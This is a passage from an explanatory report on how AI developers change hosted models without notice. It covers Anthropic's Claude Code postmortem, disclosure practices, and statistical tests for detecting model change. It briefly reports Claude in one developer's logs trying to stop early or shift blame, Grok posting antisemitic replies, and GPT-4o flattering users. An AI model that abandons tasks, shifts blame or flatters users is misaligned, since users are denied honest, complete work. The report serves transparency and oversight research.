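The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. When Claude reasons about a task, Claude Code normally keeps the reasoning in the conversation, so that its reasons for an edit remain available later. Claude Code also caches the processed conversation so that the servers don't have to process it again at every turn. After a long pause the cache expires, which makes resuming the session slow and expensive. Anthropic intended to reduce the delay and expense by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. The bug made Claude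 Code repeat the deletion at every turn for the rest of the session.

Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, so it seemed forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices. Each deletion also changed the conversation, so it no longer matched the cached copy and the servers had to process the text again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. By coincidence, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic had announced on the same day that sessions would use up their allowance faster at peak hours. Users whose allowance ran out early could plausibly blame that change rather than a bug.

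The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and employees' own use of Claude Code. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and tests that run straight through never leave a session idle. An unrelated experiment on internal versions made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and shipped a fix on 10 April.

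Idle sessions, which Anthropic called a "corner case", are routine for some people. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog note with the same title as Anthropic's post, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

The third change added a line to the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tended to be wordy, so Anthropic told it to write at most 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a command) and at most 100 in a final response unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing individual lines of the prompt to measure their effect. In one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the instruction than without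 it. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. If it means a fall from, say, 70% to 67% of tasks solved, the formula gives a sample size of about 3,800 tasks for each version. Fewer are needed if both versions run the same tasks, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. Anthropic did not publish the size of the evaluation or the results of the other evaluations, so outsiders cannot judge how far the drop exceeded chance.

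### An analysis of one developer's logs

On 2 April, three weeks before the postmortem, Stella Laurenzo filed a long complaint on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, wrote that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. The developer benvanik (2026) published the full analysis in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Claude had produced it from logs of benvanik's own work, so the data may not be Laurenzo's.

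The logs covered 6,852 sessions, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April. In them, Claude appeared to have begun editing code without first studying it.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files it had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
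| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The analysis attributed this to shallower reasoning. Anthropic had hidden Claude's reasoning from users in stages during early March, so the developer estimated its length from the length of a signature attached to each block. The two lengths had a correlation of 0.97 in 7,146 blocks where both the reasoning and the signature were visible. The estimated median reasoning length fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of the month, and was about 600 after the reasoning was fully hidden.

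These differences are large, but they come from one developer, whose work changed over the same period. The developer ran one to three sessions at a time in February, and five to ten or more across ten projects in March, so some of the fall in reading could reflect different tasks. The baseline is also small, at about 1,200 edits compared with more than 14,000 in each of the other periods, judging by the percentages in the table.

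Other parts of the analysis are weaker. A script flagged Claude trying to stop early or shift blame 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the developer had written it in response to those incidents. The analysis also treated hourly variation in estimated reasoning as a sign that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when demand was high, but the March estimates were lower outside working hours than during them, the opposite of the developer's hypothesis.

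Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub within days and copied his reply to the forum Hacker News. He said that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. The analysis's estimates fit this, since the median was about the same just before the reasoning disappeared as afterwards. Cherny named two other changes that could have mattered. On 9 February Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking, which lets Opus 4.6 decide how long to reason, and in early March it had lowered the default effort to medium.

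Replying under bcherny's comment, the analysis's author objected that the decline had persisted with effort set to maximum and adaptive thinking turned off. If that is right, neither change explains the logs. The author attributed the decline to an undisclosed limit that applied to subscribers and varied with load. Anthropic denied degrading its models to cope with demand, and nobody outside the company could check that.

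The postmortem confirmed that Claude Code had got worse and that the lower default effort was one reason. It did not confirm that hiding the model's reasoning caused harm, or that Anthropic had rationed that reasoning. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* found that the symptoms in the logs "align closely" with the three causes, though the postmortem had not verified every claim.

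The dates fit less well, because the number of files read for each edit had already fallen from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before any of the three changes. The caching bug began a week before the logs end, and the length limit came two weeks after they end. Only the change in default effort overlaps with much of the decline. Adaptive thinking is closer in date to the February fall, but Anthropic did not list it among the causes. In a Czech commentary, *Zdá se vám, že "zhloupl" váš chatbot?*, Bruno (2026) claims that Cherny confirmed that Claude did no reasoning on some turns, but this report is second-hand and the postmortem does not address it. The February decline therefore remains unexplained.

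### What Anthropic told users, and when

The postmortem appeared seven weeks after the first change. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, welcomed the postmortem's detail but said developers most need notices during an incident, even before anyone knows the cause. Kris Kang of the software company JetBrains said developers cannot tell without such information whether the problem lies in their code, their prompt or the model.

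Anthropic's staff did respond, so "silence" is not quite accurate. Cherny answered a claim that the company had secretly weakened Claude Code with "This is false", and said the lower default had appeared in the changelog and in a dialog box in the app. If so, the update was logged, but some users still missed it. One programmer on Hacker News learned of it only after output quality "nosedived", and lost about a day's work.

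For weeks, Anthropic did not say that something was broken. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that on 14 April the company still declined to answer specific questions on the record. Three days earlier, when the caching bug had already been fixed, another employee, Thariq Shihipar, wrote that Anthropic had found no evidence for the strongest claims about quality. He may have meant only the claims of deliberate degradation, but users whose sessions had lost their reasoning could easily have read his post as a denial that anything had gone wrong.

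Some users said they felt "gaslit", and some cancelled their subscriptions, according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent and said it had documented the technical causes in full. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits and opened an account on X to explain product decisions.

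Anthropic had some reason to be cautious, because not all the complaints rested on good evidence. VentureBeat describes a widely shared post claiming that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on a benchmark, but the earlier run used 6 tasks and the later one 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, which chance could explain. Nolan quotes figures from the security company Veracode that are also weak evidence of a decline, since Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks and the older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%.

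Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had cut quality to save it. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* also links such changes to an industry-wide shortage. Lower effort and shorter answers do use less computing power. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but its stated reasons for the three changes were long waits, users' costs and wordiness. The public evidence does not show which motive mattered more.

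### What the 2025 remedies could not catch

After the first postmortem, Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working from broken implementations, continuous evaluation in production, and better tools for investigating complaints without giving up privacy. These remedies may have helped in 2026, since Anthropic says it could immediately rule out a fault in the API and the servers behind it. But they addressed the API and its servers, where the 2025 faults had occurred, and the 2026 faults were in Claude Code.

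A test prompt sent straight to the API would not have exposed any of the three faults, because it would not have used Claude Code's default effort or system prompt, or come from a session that had been idle for an hour. To catch the caching bug, a production test would have had to work in Claude Code for a while, leave the session idle and then continue it. The debugging tools Anthropic had promised did not prevent a long search. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March. In 2026, as in 2025, it credited users' detailed reports with helping it find the faults.

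The new remedies address the faults more directly. Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continue testing the effect of individual lines. This method exposed the problem with the length limit. Anthropic also said more employees would use the same version of Claude Code as the public. That removes one difference between what staff and customers use, but it might not have revealed the caching bug, which Anthropic had missed even when it tested public versions.

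Anthropic is also giving its automated code reviewer more of the surrounding code. When Anthropic later ran the reviewer on the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the caching bug with this extra context and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew that the change contained a bug. The postmortem does not report how often the reviewer flags sound code, and engineers will start to ignore it if it raises too many false alarms.

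None of these tests would have stopped the cut in reasoning effort, because Anthropic had already seen a small loss of intelligence in its own tests and judged it acceptable. For changes that involve such a trade-off, it now promises gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change stays in limited use before it is extended. Users then have time to object before the change reaches everyone, but this helps only if Anthropic can distinguish their objections from ordinary complaints.

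## What developers publish about changes, and what they leave out

Someone who suspects that a chatbot has changed needs to know whether the developer altered anything and, if so, when, which part of the system was altered, and how this affected the chatbot's answers. Developers spread this information across release notes, changelogs, model names, retirement notices, published prompts, status pages and postmortems.

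Abraham and Bucknall drew up the Silent Updates Scorecard, a list of 29 questions, to measure how much outsiders can learn about model updates. They answered the questions for nine companies that offer their own models through an API (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21), using only public documents, archived copies and ordinary API access. Four separate questions covered seven hosting services, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI.

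One person did all the scoring, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. Where every company scored zero on a question, the team searched archived pages, software documentation and appendices for a counterexample. These checks reduce the risk of factual mistakes. But nobody else scored the companies independently, and a second rater might have judged some questions differently, such as how specific a note must be to count as describing a change in behaviour.

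The nine companies averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23. The answers to individual questions are more informative than these totals, because points are not weighted by how much a disclosure helps trace a change. A company can earn up to three points for giving long notice before retiring a model, but only one for naming the exact snapshot that its safety report evaluated.

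### Release notes

Developers write release notes for ordinary users, and OpenAI's were once very vague. In August 2024 OpenAI introduced an update to GPT-4o with the joke "Bug fixes and performance improvements". It said it would like to tell users exactly how the model's answers had changed, but that measuring and describing the changes was still a research problem. Its entry for GPT-4o mini that November listed only the users who would get the update.

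Recent entries are more specific. On 16 March 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…", a change users can check in their own conversations. Most entries still describe only the improvement OpenAI intended. One exception is the June 2025 entry for a voice upgrade, in which OpenAI warned of small losses in audio quality and rare sounds resembling advertisements or background music. Users who heard these sounds could learn from the entry that OpenAI knew about them.

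OpenAI's release notes mention some updates only when the company withdraws them. On 6 June 2025 OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a snapshot of its reasoning model o4-mini. It had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers, and its automated monitoring had then detected an increase in content flags. The release notes have no entry for the deployment, although OpenAI had promised five weeks before to announce even subtle updates. The withdrawal notice does not give the kind of content flagged or the size of the increase.

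OpenAI was also late to disclose its cuts to reasoning time in early 2026. It first mentioned the deliberate cuts of 10 January in the 4 February entry that disclosed the accidental cut to GPT-5.2's Extended setting. In the same entry, OpenAI said it had reduced the Standard setting again on 3 February. It called this second reduction "small" and gave no figures for any of the cuts, so users could not work out how much reasoning they had lost.

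A reader also has to know which set of notes to consult. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* are separate from its Model Release Notes and mostly cover features and subscriptions. On 29 October 2026, the day OpenAI made GPT-6 Luna flatter users less, the ChatGPT notes listed only larger usage allowances for some subscribers. The model change appeared in the Model Release Notes, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects such announcements. OpenAI explained there that the update applied to free users, users of the low-cost Go plan and signed-out users. On the Plus and Pro plans, it applied only to the model that ChatGPT can switch to after a user reaches the GPT-6 message limit. A paying user could therefore notice a change in tone partway through the day without changing any settings.

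### API changelogs

Developers write changelogs for programmers, whose software can fail when a model changes. Eight of the nine companies on the scorecard have one. These changelogs cover launches and prices well, but cover changes in the behaviour of existing models poorly. Abraham and Bucknall write that four companies document such changes, but the count beside that sentence is three. Only two companies flag changes relevant to safety.

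One useful entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* concerns GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which went on sale in the API on 22 September 2026. Three days later, OpenAI announced that it had fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding images, and recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations. The models' names did not change, so a company that had tested GPT-6 Sol on scanned invoices on 23 September could not have told from the name that its results were out of date. The entry gives the date of the fix, the models, the component and the affected tasks, but not how much worse the models had become or when the bug began.

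OpenAI was less careful with a similar case in March. When it fixed a "small bug" in how GPT-5.4 received images, it said quality might improve for some uses and told customers "No action is required". But a customer who had rewritten prompts to work around the bug would have had reason to test them again.

An entry can also reassure readers more than it should. On 3 February 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 now ran about 40% faster in the API and that the model and its weights were unchanged. This rules out retraining as the cause of any difference in the answers, but a fault in the new serving software could still change them. Anthropic's 2025 faults arose in serving software while Claude's weights stayed the same. There is no evidence that OpenAI's speed-up changed any answers.

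The changelog also records when OpenAI points an API alias to the model that ChatGPT currently uses. These entries are nearly identical and don't name a dated snapshot or describe how the new model differs from the old one, so a programmer has to look for a matching entry in the Model Release Notes.

| Date in 2026 | Alias that OpenAI set or moved | Description in the Model Release Notes |
|---|---|---|
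| 10 February | gpt-5.2-chat-latest | More measured tone, clearer advice |
| 3 March | gpt-5.3-chat-latest | More accurate answers, fewer caveats |
| 16 March | gpt-5.3-chat-latest | Fewer teasers |
| 5 May | chat-latest | No entry |
| 28 May | chat-latest | Easier to read, fewer overlong answers |
| 24 June | chat-latest | No entry |
| 6 August | chat-latest | No entry |

OpenAI also announces changes outside these two lists, so a missing entry does not prove that it left a change unannounced. For example, it described the August retuning of GPT-5.6 Sol in a separate post. But a programmer who relied on the two lists would have learned that the model had changed on three dates, but not how it had changed.

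Abraham and Bucknall credited only Mistral with including chatbot updates in its developer changelog. OpenAI is a borderline case, because its alias entries tell programmers when a newer ChatGPT model has reached the API. These entries are of little use to someone trying to explain a change in tone.

### Names that stay while models change

All nine companies use version numbers or dates in their model identifiers. Five document a way to pin software to one snapshot, and only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently points to.

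The alias deepseek-chat shows why such a list matters. DeepSeek introduced it in May 2024 and pointed it to successive models over the next nineteen months. When the company merged its general and coding models into DeepSeek-V2.5, it kept the names deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder and upgraded both to the new model. Customers' programs continued to run without edits, which is the main attraction of an alias.

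DeepSeek recorded these changes in its public release notes, but tests of the model can still be hard to interpret later. If a researcher reports that deepseek-chat gave dangerous medical advice and omits the date, the result could have come from any of ten releases. Even with the date, the researcher cannot use the alias to repeat the test on the old model.

Other companies disclose the same practice. Anthropic says in its documentation that its aliases "update over time", and Google says in its own that an auto-updated Gemini alias always points to the latest stable model. The hosting company Groq automatically moves requests for some older Llama models to newer ones.

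In May 2025, Google replaced the model behind a dated identifier, although a date in the name suggests that the model will stay the same. The identifier, which ended in 03-25, had referred to a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 6 May, Google released a newer preview, ending in 05-06, and redirected requests for the old identifier to it. Google announced this and told developers that they did not need to do anything, but programmers who had chosen the dated name to avoid surprises also received the new model. In Google's defence, it had warned customers not to expect stability by labelling the model a preview. After the change, a test result labelled 03-25 could have come from either model.

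The service around a model can also change while the model and its dated identifier stay the same. On 20 August 2026, OpenAI added an option for transparent backgrounds to an image model whose identifier ends in 2026-04-21. Nobody is likely to object to that option, but the date evidently did not guarantee that everything available under the identifier would remain unchanged.

When several companies host the same model, its name also doesn't show the numerical precision at which each company runs it. Together AI is the only one of the seven hosts on the scorecard that publishes the precision of each model it runs. It serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq does not disclose the precision at which it serves the same model. In tests of a 4-bit Llama model, Kaya found that precision can change how often a model refuses requests, so a customer who switches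 hosts could see a change in behaviour that no changelog mentions.

### Retirement notices

Developers routinely disclose a change well in advance only when they are retiring a model. In August 2026 OpenAI gave API customers six months' notice that it would shut down four transcription models, and named their replacements. ChatGPT users usually get less notice. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, fifteen days later. In May it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

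A notice may be published later than the date printed on it. Releasebot records both the printed date and the date it first found each announcement. OpenAI's notice that it planned to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026 is dated 23 November, but Releasebot first found it on 3 December. If OpenAI published the notice that late, users had 20 days' warning instead of 30. Releasebot may instead have been slow to find it, though it found some other announcements on the day they were dated.

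In their notices, developers say when a model will be removed and often what will replace it, but they rarely describe how the replacement behaves. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models, and OpenAI did not compare these with GPT-5.1 in its notice.

Retiring a model also removes evidence, because outsiders can no longer give the old and new models the same questions. They have to save the old model's answers during the notice period. Sometimes another service keeps the old model available for longer. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September, which left 143 more days for comparisons. The Bedrock copy is an imperfect baseline, because a host's filters and serving software can differ from the developer's.

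### Published system prompts

When a developer publishes its system prompts, readers can compare the old and new wording. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, though these do not apply to the API. In its release notes, OpenAI describes prompt changes without printing the text. On 22 January 2026 it said that GPT-5.2 Instant's new prompt would make the model "more conversational", and in May 2025 it mentioned revised instructions on when GPT-4o should generate an image. Readers of these entries know what OpenAI intended but cannot check the wording for possible unintended effects.

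xAI, the company behind Grok, began publishing its prompts after a scandal. On 14 May 2025 Grok started to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt of the bot that answers posts there. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

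GitHub stores every published version of a file and the time of each edit. In early July this history showed that xAI had added an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. The new instruction was an obvious possible cause, and xAI soon removed it. Without the public history, outsiders would not have known which wording to examine.

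xAI's explanation of 12 July pointed to something the history could not show. The company said that an update to code upstream of the bot had been active for 16 hours. Outdated code and instructions had made Grok echo the tone and views of users' posts, including extremist ones, while the underlying model had not changed. Outsiders cannot check this account or determine how much the published instruction contributed. Two changes close together in time could both have played a part, and readers of the repository could see only one of them.

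The published prompt therefore has to match what the live system receives, and only the developer can confirm that it does. A chatbot on a social network also reads posts, search results and instructions inserted by other software, any of which can change its replies. Publishing the prompt might not have exposed the May change, because an employee who can alter the live prompt without permission can also leave the public copy unchanged.

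Readers cannot learn from a prompt alone how a model will respond to it, even if the prompt is complete and accurate. Anthropic itself needed evaluations to discover that its length limit for Claude Code did harm. Outsiders can use a public prompt to form a hypothesis about the model's behaviour, but they still have to test it on the model.

### Status pages and postmortems

Status pages are the fastest channel for disclosing outright failures, but they work poorly for declines in answer quality. Anthropic announced within minutes that requests were failing in June 2026, but took about five weeks to report that Sonnet 4's answers had got worse in 2025.

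Postmortems take even longer to appear but are much more informative. They can identify the component at fault, the dates, the models affected and why tests missed the problem. Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 included all of these, eight days after a much briefer notice on its status page.

Developers choose which faults to write postmortems about. OpenAI wrote two posts about GPT-4o's flattery and one sentence about the withdrawn o4-mini snapshot. Developers also can only write about faults they have found. Comparing companies by their number of postmortems would therefore penalise those that look hardest for faults and write most openly about them.

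### Matching a safety report to the model in service

System cards and similar reports contain the most detailed evidence about behaviour. Seven of the nine companies on the scorecard publish numerical safety results, and six compare new versions with old ones. But it is difficult to establish which system the results apply to.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Programmers can call a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card does not state which snapshot produced the results. None of the seven companies that run a chatbot, including OpenAI with ChatGPT, discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

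Anthropic came closest to meeting the scorecard's standard. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, each of its model identifiers has referred to one fixed snapshot. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version, except for some results on dangerous capabilities. For those, Anthropic reported the highest score across several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is sensible for estimating the worst case, but it does not describe the model customers use.

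Even when a developer names the snapshot, outsiders have to take its word for it, because the provider's own software fills in the model name in an API response and none of the nine companies lets anyone check that name against the evaluated system. The companies also don't tie their usage policies to particular model versions, so a reader cannot always tell which rules applied when the developer measured a model's refusals.

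Another difficulty is tracking one model over time, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows. OpenAI compares GPT-5.6 with undated "recent snapshots" of earlier models and warns that their scores may differ from those it published at launch. It also changes its test questions, policies and automated graders between cards. If a model scores 0.95 in one card and 0.92 in the next, the model may have become worse, or the grader may have become stricter.

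Comparisons within one card avoid most of this problem and can reveal regressions before launch. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each. For a fair comparison, it had GPT-5.5 do the same, and it graded the replies automatically. The estimated share of replies with disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% for GPT-5.5 to 0.07% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of disallowed replies on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that the increase did not materially change the model's overall risk. These figures, like the card's main tests of disallowed content, are for the model alone, without the filters that protect users in service. They help show whether training made the model worse, but not how often users will see such content.

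Replicate, a company that hosts models, shows that a provider can at least tie a name permanently to one version. It identifies each version by a content hash, a short string that software calculates from a model's files. Changing even one character in those files produces a different hash, so a modified model automatically gets a new identifier. Old versions remain available through Replicate's API, so a researcher who records the hash during a test can request the same version a year later. DeepSeek's alias does not allow this.

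Abraham and Bucknall conclude that a matching hash lets an evaluator verify that two versions are bit-for-bit identical. This is true only if Replicate reports its hashes correctly, since users cannot calculate a hash from a model's answers. The hash covers the stored files but not the chip that runs them or the way a server groups requests, both of which can alter outputs. It can therefore show that a name now refers to a different model, but it cannot prove which model is running.

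Replicate gets little credit for this advantage on the scorecard. It scored three out of four, the same as Amazon Bedrock, Azure, Google's Vertex AI and Groq. Only Together AI earned the point for disclosing precision, so these five must all have earned the point for fixed identifiers, which hosts can get with a content hash or any other identifier that never changes.

A developer with secret weights could use the same method without revealing them. It could calculate a single hash for the weights, system prompt and filter settings, publish it in the system card and return it with every answer. A user who saw a different hash would know that something had changed since the evaluation. The hash would not show whether the developer had retrained the model or corrected a spelling mistake in the prompt, so a separate hash for each component would be more useful.

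## How outsiders detect that a hosted model has changed

Outsiders cannot check which system a provider is running, so they have to infer changes from its answers. In change detection, a researcher gives a model the same prompts on two dates and uses a statistical test to check whether both sets of answers come from the same distribution, without judging whether they have become better or worse.

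### A null hypothesis and two kinds of error

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples of answers. For a prompt *x*, let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives the answer *y* at the earlier date, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) the probability at the later one. The null hypothesis is that *P* and *Q* are equal for every prompt in the set. The researcher reduces the two samples to one number, the test statistic, and calculates its p-value, the probability of getting a number at least that large if nothing has changed. A p-value below a chosen level, often 5%, counts as a detection.

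If the developer has published the model's weights, researchers can generate the reference sample from their own copy and test whether a hosting company serves the model unaltered.

The test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Larger samples make missed changes rarer but cost more. To keep false alarms from accumulating in continuous monitoring, *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses e-values, statistics that average at most 1 while nothing has changed. A researcher can keep a running product of the e-values and raise the alarm when it passes 20. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

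The test has to allow for the random choice of tokens, which varies the answers of an unchanged model. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how much. The model gives each possible next token *i* a score *zᵢ*, and the serving software turns these scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

If two tokens score 2 and 1 and the others are negligible, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and almost 100% near zero.

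Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, because the scores fluctuate slightly with the chip and the number of requests it processes together. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that the probabilities it returned fluctuated around their averages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again.

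### Comparing features of the text

One approach is to measure ordinary properties of the answers, such as their length. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had five older OpenAI models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They measured each text's word count, share of long words, emotional tone and perplexity, which is how hard another model (here GPT-2) finds the text to predict. They then compared the distribution of each feature with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, whose statistic is the widest gap between two cumulative distributions:

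*D* = maxₓ |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|

*F*₁(*x*) is the share of texts in the first sample with a value of *x* or less, *F*₂(*x*) is the same share for the second sample, and *D* is the largest gap between the two. If 40% of the old answers and 70% of the new ones have at most 100 words, and the gap is no wider at any other length, *D* is 0.30. With *n* texts in each sample, *D* exceeds roughly 1.36 × √(2/*n*) by chance alone one time in twenty. For 100 texts per sample, this threshold is 0.19, so a *D* of 0.30 would count as a detection.

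Testing a dozen features makes a false alarm more likely than testing one. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Fisher's method instead combines *k* p-values into one statistic, −2 Σ ln *pᵢ*, and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom. It is valid only if the features are independent, and features of the same text often are not.

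The perplexity test raised no false alarm when both samples came from the same model, and it told the two models apart in all four pairs of different models that Dima and colleagues tried. Word count and the share of long words worked about as well as more complex measures, but the frequency of common verbs was unreliable.

If an update arrives during collection or reaches only some requests, a sample can contain answers from both versions, which reduces the measured difference. If the new model's share of the text is *δ* higher in the second sample than in the first, the expected gap is *δ* times the gap between unmixed samples. For two of the OpenAI models, the unmixed gap in perplexity was 0.365, so a *δ* of 5% should give a gap of 0.018 and a *δ* of 1% a gap of 0.004. The threshold for 22,000 texts per sample is 0.013, and the test did detect differences of 5% and miss differences of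 1%. Word count was more sensitive. With 11,000 texts per sample, it detected a 3% difference 97% of the time, but never a 2% difference.

These results probably make the method look better than it is. The p-values in the 1% comparisons were 1.000 and 0.995, which independent samples would rarely produce, so the paired collections may have shared many of the same texts. Samples from two different dates share none, so chance variation would make the test separate detectable changes from undetectable ones less consistently.

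The method can also detect an edit to a system prompt. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews with its normal prompt, 3,000 with an added line calling it the "darkest and saddest LLM ever", and 3,000 with a line calling it the "brightest and happiest". Both lines began by telling the model to ignore them. The effect was not obvious in individual reviews, but the distribution of emotional tone had clearly shifted, with p-values below 10⁻²⁴. Both lines made the reviews gloomier on average, although someone who knew only the wording would probably have expected the "brightest and happiest" line to make them more cheerful.

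The main drawback is the amount of text required. A sample of 8,800 texts from the two most capable OpenAI models contained between 0.9 and 2.5 million tokens. At $12 per million tokens, the price that Chauvin and colleagues assume for GPT-4.1's output, one sample would cost about $11 to $30, which is affordable once a month but not every hour.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao and colleagues compare the answers token by token. Their method uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two answers are. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, and gives zero to answers to different prompts. The statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy:

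MMD = E[*k*(*a*, *a*′)] + E[*k*(*b*, *b*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*a*, *b*)]

Here *a* and *a*′ are answers from the earlier sample, *b* and *b*′ are from the later one, *k* is the kernel and E is an average over pairs. The MMD is large if answers resemble others from their own date more than those from the other date. To find the p-value, the researcher pools the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the MMD. The p-value is the share of these splits that produce an MMD at least as large as the original MMD.

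In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages. With an average of ten 50-token answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting quantized models and models that watermark their output, which means choosing tokens in a statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-made. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected a brief round of further training more than half the time, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts were from Wikipedia, so a researcher doesn't have to guess which subject an update concerns.

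In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints (each is one model as served by one provider) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. At the 5% significance level, chance alone would produce one or two such results. Some endpoints differed more from Meta's version than a completely different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

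The kernel determines which differences count. One that checks only whether answers are correct makes the method a test of accuracy. *AgentProv* (2026) uses one that checks whether a model chose the same software tool, which extends the method to systems that act for their users. The Hamming kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss changes in which words appear together. Suppose a model used to answer "Yes, safe" half the time and "No, dangerous" the other half, and now answers "Yes, dangerous" and "No, safe" equally often. The model no longer gives either of its old answers, but each word is as common in its position as before, so the MMD is zero. Real updates are unlikely to balance this exactly.

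*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) raises a more practical objection. In its experiments, the test detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5% of the time, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. The test also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different serving software, even at a reputable provider. The paper treats these distances as false alarms, which is right for checking whether a provider has swapped the weights, but they are correct detections for a customer who wants to know whether the answers have changed.

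Researchers can run more exact tests if a model's weights are public. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that compares one answer from the hosted model with about 100 from a local copy to check whether the hosted model's choices are typical. *DiFR*'s own method fixes the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices, so that the two models' tokens can be compared directly. Neither method works for a closed model such as GPT or Claude, because outsiders have no trusted copy.

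### Tracking the log probabilities of one token

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens as well as the token the software picked. These numbers reveal small shifts that would otherwise take thousands of answers to notice. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token of output and record the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. They repeat this *N* times at each date and average the results for each token. If a token is missing from one reply's list, they give it the lowest value on that list. The statistic is the average absolute difference:

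*S* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ |*āᵢ* − *b̄ᵢ*|

Here *m* is the number of different tokens that appeared, and *āᵢ* and *b̄ᵢ* are the average log probabilities of token *i* at the two dates. The p-value comes from random shuffles of the pooled replies, as in the kernel test.

In an invented example, only two tokens are possible and an update moves their probabilities from 90% and 10% to 88% and 12%.

| | Token A | Token B |
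|---|---|---|
| Average log probability before | −0.11 (90%) | −2.30 (10%) |
| Average log probability after | −0.13 (88%) | −2.12 (12%) |
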